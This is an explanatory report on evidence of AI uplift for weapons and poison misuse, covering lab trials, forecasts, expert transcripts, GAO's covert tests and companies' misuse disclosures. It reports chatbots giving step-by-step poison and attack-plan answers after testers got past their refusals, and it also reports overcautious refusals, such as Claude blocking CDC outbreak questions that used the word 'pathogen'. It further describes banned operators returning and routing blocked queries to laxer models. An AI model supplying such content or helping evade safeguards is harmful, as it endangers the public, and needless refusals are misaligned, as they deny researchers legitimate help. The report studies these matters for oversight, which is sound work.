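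### What participants found helpful

Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used chatbots more than any single website. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any individual AI model. The AI group could choose from several models, so its appreciation of AI may have been spread across them. The rating still makes sense, because someone learning to handle cells without contaminating them may learn more from watching it done than from reading an accurate description.

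Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it was helping. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which suggests that the AI users were disappointed with the chatbots and not just worn down by the work.

Some participants barely used the chatbots, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. Hong and colleagues think more skilled users might have gained more. But people who used AI heavily did no better at cell culture than people who used it lightly, and uploading more images made no apparent difference. These comparisons are hard to interpret because people whose experiments are failing have more reason to ask for help, so heavy use could accompany poor results even if it helped.

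### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

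Both forecasts were too high, and the one for the AI group was too high by much more than chance can explain. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. The trial could not show whether AI helped a little. Its clearest finding is that novices with the AI of mid-2025 finished far less often than most informed people had expected.

Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner. But they may have been closest on the relative effect of AI. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the pooled estimate for the core sequence, whereas the superforecasters' imply a doubling. There were only 17 virologists, so this is weak evidence.

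The result changed forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. They had given a median 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. That result would have raised their median estimate to 0.7%.

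### A pilot at Los Alamos

The closest parallel is *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. The task, making harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, took about three days.

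On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least that much in about one in four such trials by chance. Everyone who failed could then try again, and one more person in each group succeeded, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without, although the paper gives the second total as three of five. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the second attempts are weaker evidence of what either group could have done alone.

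The researchers' observations are more informative than the scores. In early sessions, they gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could speak and interpret video, expecting beginners to prefer it. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not seem to make such mistakes, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

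Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos conclude that studies like theirs should not aim for statistical significance. People vary too much and laboratory trials are too small, they argue, so researchers should instead record in detail where and how AI helps. They also recommend a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, since a task that most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. Such a task can be too hard, however. In Active Site's trial, hardly anyone finished the core sequence even with AI, and the researchers learned most from the individual steps. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would partly avoid this problem.

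### Was tacit knowledge the obstacle?

One explanation for the low success rates is that chatbots cannot pass on tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, and that assessments of AI's biological risk have neglected this. On that view, novices with no mentor would fail however good their chatbot was.

Brent and McKelvey hold nearly the opposite view. They argue that people can put into words most of what a technical project needs, and that models can therefore supply it. In conversations with three models from 2024, they obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance on producing a dangerous virus, and they concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon. Nobody carried out the instructions. Active Site's participants had stronger models, an equipped laboratory and easier goals, and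 about 95% of them did not finish. Their results show that the accuracy of a model's answers to experts who know what to ask is a poor guide to what a beginner can do with the same model. They do not refute Brent and McKelvey, who have in mind someone with more determination and perhaps more than 156 hours.

The results for individual tasks did not fully support either view. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected. They acknowledge that this challenges the usual assumption that cell culture relies heavily on tacit knowledge, since it requires careful technique and the ability to recognise unhealthy cells by eye. The participants had no teacher, but they could watch YouTube, and some tacit knowledge may be quite easy to show on video even if it is hard to write down.

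Jia and colleagues group laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can pick up basic techniques in weeks. Other skills, such as following a full procedure and recognising common failures, take weeks to months, and adapting a procedure to new conditions can take years. By this measure, eight weeks would be enough for basic technique and barely enough for following a procedure or recognising failures, which roughly matches what the novices achieved. Jia and colleagues worry most about forms of misuse that would need only the basic skills.

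Molecular cloning, by contrast, requires people to choose the right pieces of DNA, an important step that they do at a computer. Hong and colleagues counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most appeared to have failed at the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had ordered the correct pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. This raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

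The 41% may overstate the ability of novices in general, since people who chose the right materials were perhaps more careful at the bench too. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. Still, their finding affects what the trial implies about better chatbots, which could help a good deal if bad advice was a large part of the obstacle, but not much if the main obstacle was poor manual skill.

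### Would newer models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues expect they might. Models from 2026 avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes and are much better at handling badly worded questions, which matters for beginners. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

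Models' advice on laboratory work is still far from perfect. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests whether models can adapt a published laboratory procedure as working scientists did, including any later steps that the change affects. In results from August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

Hong and colleagues describe their result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and warn against using it to estimate the worst that the newest models could do. They expect people to become better at using chatbots, and other developers to build tools that make the models more useful in a laboratory.

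Only a new trial could settle the matter, and no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the work. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected little change, predicting that 7% of an AI group would complete the core sequence in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may prove as wrong as the first ones, but too low rather than too high. Parry and colleagues note that models' test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

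### Novices or trained users

Another criticism is that the trial studied the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. AI would also help trained people first, so a company that waited for novices to succeed would learn of the risk late.

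Some of the best-known biological attackers had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees who worked on its biological weapons, and American investigators concluded that a government biodefence scientist had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters.

Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. If a country has a thousand untrained adults for every biologist, and people in both groups are equally likely to want to cause mass death, novices are the greater danger unless a biologist is more than a thousand times as likely to succeed. Biologists may well have that large an advantage at present, since a novice's chance of completing a whole weapon could be close to zero. But a small increase in that chance for millions of novices could matter more than a large increase for a few thousand biologists.

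Hong and colleagues partly agree with their critics. They suggest that novices gained little because they could not recognise wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions, and that this may be why trained researchers have reported better results with AI. Within the trial, people with more biology experience did not benefit noticeably more from AI, but the researchers could check this only for cell culture, and nobody in the trial had much experience. Half of the participants were in biological subjects, so the trial included some of the people the review expects to gain most, though they lacked practice at the bench.

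No one seems to have published a laboratory uplift trial with trained scientists. In a METR (2026) post about the lessons of the novice trial, Luca Righetti explains that such trials are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, which makes small groups difficult to compare. One remedy is to compare each person with themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did for their written questions.

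For trials like Active Site's, money is a smaller obstacle than time and skilled staff. The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A team of four worked on it for more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. Companies usually release a model within days or weeks of finishing it, which is too little time for a trial of this kind.

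Righetti therefore wants trials roughly every six months, not tied to any one release, with quicker tests of each model in between. Companies would develop their safeguards in advance and tighten them if a trial found a serious effect. He acknowledges that this works only where a release can be reversed. A company can add a classifier to a chatbot it runs itself, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

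## Expert testers and government auditors

A laboratory trial such as Active Site's takes a team more than a year, but a single expert can red-team a chatbot in an evening and judge the answers on the spot. Red-teaming mainly adds this expert judgement to the evidence from an uplift trial. A specialist can usually tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, which novices struggle to do, and knows whether an answer contains anything new.

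However, red-teaming usually has no comparison group. (RAND's 2024 exercise was an exception, because some teams had only the internet.) An expert who obtains a dangerous answer has shown that the model will give it, but not how much of it a search engine would have supplied. Experts' results also don't show what a beginner would get from the same model.

### The biosecurity transcripts

In April 2026, the New York Times article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had shared with the newspaper. AI companies had enlisted some of these experts to look for catastrophic risks in their products.

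David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested a chatbot in the summer of 2025 for a company that wanted it examined before release. The answers alarmed him, partly because the chatbot raised points he had not thought to ask about. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product, so outsiders cannot check whether the released version still gives such answers.

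Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared his conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, though he appears to have done much of this testing on his own initiative. He concluded that the companies should restrict much more biological information to approved users. Another scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, tested a Google research tool. He found errors in its answer but thought it could still have helped a malicious person significantly.

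The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the chatbots' ideas creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The article also quotes Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, who doubted that an amateur could make a virus by following instructions but worried about experienced people using AI.

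These opinions support the argument that trained people may gain more from AI than novices do. No laboratory trial with trained scientists has been published, so reactions like Relman's are some of the only evidence on the question. An expert's surprise suggests that an answer went beyond what he or she already knew, but this is one person's informal comparison, and a surprising idea may not work. Nobody carried out the chatbots' suggestions, so the transcripts should be grouped with the evidence from written plans.

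Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. OpenAI said one of Esvelt's examples would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do so. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible text and what a person would need to act. She added that Anthropic accepts that being cautious means refusing some harmless biology questions.

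Google said its own biologists had judged the information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations to be public and harmless. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including the anonymous scientist's. Google thus came close to conceding that the earlier model should have refused them, whether or not the answers would have helped an attacker.

Readers cannot settle the disagreement because the newspaper, with good reason, withheld the most dangerous details. Readers also cannot tell how many uneventful conversations the experts had for each one they shared. Nearly everyone involved has an interest in the outcome. The companies have products to defend, Esvelt has campaigned on biological risks for years, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, none of the companies denied in their published replies that the conversations were genuine.

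### The US government's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested chatbots more systematically. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms in April 2026.

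After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, one involving explosives and the other an attack on the power grid. It randomly assigned two platforms to each. The published results identify the platforms only by letter, so nobody can use them to rank the companies. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran the experiment once with each platform.

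The companies did not know about the tests. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), recounts that the investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people with little knowledge of AI. They planned to stop as soon as a platform produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours if it produced none.

Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators' prepared prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then got past the safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common, and obtained an attack plan from each platform in less than 12 hours.

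GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. It judged all four sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. By "viable" it meant that a person could probably carry out the plan, not that the attack would succeed. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investigators did not build anything or test every step, and that they found mistakes, such as a map with roads in the wrong places.

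The finding is stronger than an expert's impression of a transcript because the investigators compared parts of the plans with the real world, but it still covers only written plans. GAO also concluded that misuse of AI is a "growing" risk, but one round of tests cannot show that a risk is growing.

GAO made no recommendations. It usually audits the work of the US government, so this audit was something of a departure, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) points out. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, has promised an early hearing on AI risks.

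All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google and OpenAI pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Anthropic also objected to GAO's comparison of the models. The company says it designs its safeguards in layers because it assumes that any one of them can fail.

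Current products may well do better on these tests, as the companies say, but nobody appears to have published a repeat that would show how much better.

### How often safeguards fail

A single failure shows that a safeguard can fail but provides very little evidence of how often it does. A platform that withstood nine out of ten attempts like GAO's would still have had a one in ten chance of failing the only attempt GAO made. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on information technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged that the tests were not a statistically significant sample.

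Together, the four results are a little more informative. If the investigators had an even chance of success on each platform, they would succeed on all four only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). So the safeguards in place in spring 2026 probably did not usually stop people with this much skill and patience. Someone less skilled might have given up after the first refusals, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience and the topic.

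The failure rate also depends on what one counts. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy, as Brinsa reports. That is a failure rate of 0.9% per response, which sounds reassuring. But a person who wants to cause harm can keep asking. If each response had the same small chance of falling short, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 325 would be

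1 − (322/325)³²⁵ ≈ 95%

and about 75 requests would be enough for an even chance. This is only an illustration. Responses in the same conversation are not independent, and one substandard answer is seldom a whole plan. OpenAI was also grading its own product. Still, the calculation shows how a company can truthfully report that almost every answer met its policy while GAO truthfully reports that the platform failed.

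One company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, its model had given harmless answers to about a third, refused a third and suggested something safer in response to a third. According to FedScoop, Walsh agreed that this almost showed off the company's safeguards, but said his investigators had still obtained what they were after.

A study that repeats its requests can estimate how often a chatbot assists. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, and CNN published a test of ten chatbots in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses, according to GMA's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Such rates, like the refusal rates that commercial testing firms publish, apply only to the requests the testers chose. A set of blunt requests will make a chatbot look safer than a set of subtle ones.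 Attackers will choose requests that work, so even a well-measured average may understate what a persistent one can get.

### Whether the answer beats a search engine

GAO acknowledges that the information the chatbots gave was not new. It sees the danger in how quickly the platforms turned that information into a plan, taking hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, the uplift is the labour saved, which could matter a good deal to someone with little patience or experience.

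However, all four tests used a chatbot, so the "weeks or months" are an estimate, with no comparison to work done without one. Such estimates can be wrong. GPT-4 saved no time in OpenAI's 2024 trial, although the 2026 models are far more capable. GAO could have tested its claim by adding an internet-only group and having its experts grade the plans blind. The same method would help assess the biosecurity transcripts, since the companies and the experts disagree mainly about what the answers add to public sources.

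A failed safeguard can matter even if the answer is easy to find elsewhere, because the same weakness might let through one that is hard to find. It is uncertain how far this applies to GAO's results, because companies do not protect every subject equally. Anthropic, for example, describes its threshold for refusing biological requests as aggressive, so a safeguard that failed on explosives might have held on biology. Biological safeguards also failed in the transcripts, but those come from different models and testers, so they can't be used to determine whether biological safeguards fail less often.

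### Invited and covert testers

AI companies cooperate with many government tests. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse. It gave the British researchers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards, and access to its internal monitoring models, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic has given American and British government researchers access to its classifiers and to Claude during development. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the US government has since extended its own programme for testing unreleased models to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

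With this kind of access, testers can examine the model and its safeguards separately to find out which failed, and the company can then fix the problem before release. GAO's investigators saw only what a customer sees. After the tests, one company suspended their account and two others deleted parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

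Covert testers also examine the product that the public uses, as Reuters journalists did when they tested chatbots on phishing. The company cannot prepare for them or treat their accounts differently, and they can publish without the company's permission, which Relman could not do. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, provide some of the same independence, but the company sets the rules.

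Covert testing can be slow to produce public results. GAO released its report about seven months after its tests, long enough for all four companies to change their products. But GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked for them, so they could look for the cause of each failure using inside access that GAO's investigators lacked.

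## What AI companies found in their users' biology and chemistry chats

GAO's investigators posed as attackers, but AI companies have records of what real users ask, and some of these became public in 2026. The Wall Street Journal described conversations in which people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research.

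### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, starting in summer 2025, when OpenAI upgraded the chatbot. The newspaper's sources were current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons, according to Pearl's *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons.

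Some people received step-by-step answers that employees thought a high-school biology student could have followed, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that experts on biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". Outsiders cannot check either judgement without the full conversations.

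The failures in Active Site's laboratory trial showed that people cannot always use an accurate answer. Those failures are only limited reassurance about poisons, though, because making a poison may take less skill than assembling a virus.

The number of dangerous answers is also unknown. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다* (이, 2026), a Korean account of the investigation, adds that not everyone who asked got the same level of detail, and that nobody has confirmed whether these people were preparing crimes or testing the chatbot. Pearl places the hundreds of users in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder counts them from that summer onward, which could mean a whole year. Either way, they are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, though the figure can include only the people OpenAI noticed.

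In one conversation, a user asked how to make a toxin, received thorough guidance and then said they wanted to kill their parents, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). None of the accounts reports that anyone was harmed.

OpenAI banned the users. According to most accounts, it did not notify the authorities, but TechNews' *AI 淪為恐攻幫兇？* (2026) says the company left "most" cases unreported, which would mean it reported a few. OpenAI told the newspaper that it refers such conversations to law enforcement when it sees a credible real-world danger. If it reported nobody, it evidently did not think the remark about the parents met that standard.

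OpenAI also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The bans are evidence that it can identify some attempts, but at least some of these users had already received answers before it banned them.

In July 2025, OpenAI warned publicly that a new product, ChatGPT Agent, might help novices create biological threats (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). That summer it also internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk, for much the same reason. According to The Decoder, it lowered the rating in the autumn even though employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

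The executives' worry had some basis. Digi.no reports that earlier in 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship because the model refused questions containing the word "pathogen". But the case for leniency is much weaker when someone asks how to poison a person, and a model that can tell the two requests apart can answer the first and refuse the second.

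### What is known about chemical harm

The most common requests in the ChatGPT conversations concerned poisons. OpenAI's capability thresholds cover only harm on a mass scale, so they do not apply to a person who poisons a relative, and the uplift trials have hardly studied that kind of harm.

The two trials that studied chemical weapons had different results. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift, while Anthropic found a significant gain with Claude Mythos 5. Differences in the models or in participants' training could explain this, as could chance, since Anthropic's trial was very small. In both trials, participants only wrote plans.

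Chemical plots also seem easier to carry out than biological ones. In the database that Gupta and colleagues cite, the share of plots that led to use of the agent was about twice as high for chemical plots. If plotters often managed without a chatbot, a chatbot may have less to add. But a small amount of help may be enough for a chemical plotter to succeed, while a biological plotter would still face years of work.

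Security experts worry more about biology than about chemical attacks. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey in which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned more than 100 specialists in national security. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts' top concern was biology that could cause a pandemic. That makes sense if threats are ranked by how many people could die in one event, but ranking them by how often somebody tries might well put poisons first, as they were in the ChatGPT conversations.

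### A toxin plot in India

Chat records became evidence in at least one criminal case involving a toxin. In November 2025, anti-terrorism police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up an alleged plot by a doctor from Hyderabad and two younger accomplices. According to an assessment by the company Indago Technologies, cited in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), the doctor had turned his apartment into a makeshift laboratory and took direction from a handler in an Islamic State affiliate. The group allegedly planned to poison water supplies, food and crowded markets in several cities.

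The doctor had used search engines and at least one public chatbot to look up chemicals and possible suppliers. Officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history, according to Inc., which cites The Indian Express. Investigators concluded that police stopped the alleged plot before he had isolated the toxin or turned it into a weapon, and nobody was poisoned.

The chatbot's contribution looks modest on this evidence. The doctor had medical training, a handler and a search engine, and neither the Indago assessment nor the report of his chat history shows that ChatGPT gave him information he could not have found elsewhere, though it may have saved him time. His failure is consistent with the history of such plots. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents worldwide involving the same toxin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

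The case also shows that chat histories can help the police, because they record in detail what a suspect asked and in what order. A borrowed book or a talk with an accomplice may leave no record at all. Alexe points out, however, that a plotter who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no chat history with any company.

### Five research projects that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Unlike most of the people who asked ChatGPT about poisons, the people in its five biology cases were working scientists, most of them apparently with laboratories and state funding. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries, partly because naming them could put the scientists in danger.

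In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus to spread more easily and escape the immune system. Work that gives an organism a new or stronger property is called gain-of-function research, and scientists also use it to develop vaccines. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

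Anthropic's classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, the most worrying part of the project. But the research went ahead, and Claude later helped edit documents about it.

In the second case, a researcher outside the United States was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, Claude helped the researcher plan experiments, analyse data, interpret published research and edit text. The plan was at an early stage, but it included altering the virus in ways that could make it more dangerous to people. The researcher's colleagues probably had samples of the virus.

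All of these exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models kept the researcher to these two, and it estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. Both claims are plausible but open to question. The researcher may have chosen the weaker models because they cost less, and Anthropic does not describe any failed attempt to use a stronger one. The models also helped design a study and decide which experiments to run first, which is more than clerical work even if a weak model does it badly.

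In the third case, somebody used Claude Opus 5 to write a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The application concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and came from a state-linked laboratory equipped to handle dangerous pathogens. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The proposed research aimed to find which genes help these viruses defeat the immune system, and to weaken a virus by removing one of them. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that ability, but the classifiers let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

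The fourth case was a state-supported project to catalogue toxins from venomous animals and design improved versions with AI. The researcher wanted new painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the catalogued molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. In the fifth, a scientist in a national research programme used Claude to redesign a range of toxins and write quarterly progress reports, and told it to describe some of the agents vaguely. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from countries where it is not available.

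The classifiers hardly interfered with the last two projects, which Anthropic says was intended. It had built them to keep novices from getting the information needed to make known mass-casualty weapons, and these users were experts working on new molecules that might become medicines. Stricter classifiers could have stopped them, but would also have stopped much drug research. Anthropic has since put stronger restrictions on its most capable models, though none of the five users had access to those models.

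Anthropic selected the five cases because they were notable. In a less selective review, it examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic does not say how many did, so readers cannot calculate a rate of dangerous use, but the review suggests that the five cases are unusual even among users whom Anthropic has particular reason to watch.

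### Whether a company can infer intent

Anthropic treated several features of these cases as warning signs, including the military institute, the hidden locations and the vague progress reports. All have innocent explanations too. Armies develop vaccines, and scientists may be vague to protect unpublished results. Scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable have to hide their location even to get help with routine work, and most of the 35 efforts were routine.

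Several warning signs together are better evidence than one, but they may still be stronger evidence of secrecy than of weapons. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that he found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning, but did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon from it.

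Even a scientist's sincere account of their work might not show whether it is meant for weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them what the work was for. If one of them had used a chatbot, even perfect knowledge of that researcher's intentions would have revealed nothing wrong.

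Open malice is easier to recognise, as with the ChatGPT user who spoke of killing their parents. Anthropic argues that people who reveal such aims are usually unsophisticated, and that capable people hide them. This is probably right for biological weapons, which require skill, but it is less reassuring for poisons, since an unsophisticated person may well be able to poison someone.

Anthropic could ban the users in the fourth and fifth cases without determining their intentions, because they were in countries where it does not permit use. That rule is easy to apply, but it is a crude way to reduce biological risk. It does not stop a scientist in a permitted country from doing the same work, and it bars a doctor in a forbidden country from getting help with harmless research. Anthropic's longer-term answer is to limit its models' most advanced biological abilities to users whose identity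 and institution it has checked.

### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic has good reasons to conceal the scientists' identities, but without names, countries or transcripts, outsiders cannot judge whether it understood the projects correctly. According to Volz, two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before its release. Reviewing a finished report is a much weaker check than examining the conversations behind it.

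Weber described the cases as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. This goes well beyond Anthropic, which presents them as evidence of dual-use research, not of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse. Weber once oversaw the Pentagon's biological defence programmes, and that experience may justify his suspicion, but the published evidence establishes only that state-linked scientists did dual-use research and concealed their locations.

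Anthropic also has an interest in what it reports. The first two cases make its classifiers look good, and the other three support its argument for checking who users are and keeping records of what they do. That doesn't make the findings false, and Anthropic also disclosed two facts that a company seeking only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left out. A banned operator was back within days, and Claude wrote much of the code that this operator used to send blocked biology questions to other companies' models.

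The Wall Street Journal's investigation relied partly on insiders whose account OpenAI had not chosen to publish, so it is less likely to flatter the company. But readers do not know who the insiders are, how many of the conversations they saw or why they came forward.

Both sources cover only what the companies could see. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations, and the platform in the first case used such a service to hide what its users were asking. The five cases and the 35 research efforts are therefore minimum counts. One remedy would be to let an independent body read a sample of the conversations in confidence. Governments already test unreleased models on similar terms.

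### Why banned users came back

A banned user can open another account. The operator in the first case regained access within days of the ban in May 2026. Within weeks, it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop its platform, and its customers were still reaching Claude through other businesses. Anthropic was still banning accounts connected with the group when it published the report.

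The operator had a commercial reason to persist because its customers were scientists, some of whom had grown frustrated with refusals. The reseller in the third case also served many people at once, and it shared some infrastructure with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. A business that sells access can spread the small cost of replacing a closed account over many customers.

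Competition between AI companies also weakens a ban. The platform in the first case turned to models with looser safeguards for requests that Claude would refuse, so one company's classifiers mattered less to the platform's customers than the safeguards of the most lenient model they could reach. This is why Anthropic shared its findings with other companies. Sharing can help several companies close accounts at once, but it has no effect on an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

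Bans still have some value because they interrupt work, make it harder and may push people toward less capable models, as Anthropic believes happened in the second case. But a ban, unlike a refusal, can make the company lose track of the research, because it has to find the user again if they return under a new name.

### When to alert the authorities

No US federal law requires AI companies to report users who ask how to make weapons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Each company decides whether to report them. A shooting in Canada has become the main test of whether that is acceptable, although it had nothing to do with biology or chemistry.

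In June 2025, OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account over activity related to gun violence and did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then committed suicide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. Victims and their families have since filed dozens of lawsuits, and the provincial government sued in September.

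The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that managers chose only to suspend the account. OpenAI says the conversations justified a suspension but did not meet its higher internal standard for reporting to the police, and it denies that particular executives were involved. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) stresses in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that much remains unproven, including how specific the conversations were and whether a report would have prevented the killings. A court may also decide that OpenAI's standard was lower or higher than the law requires.

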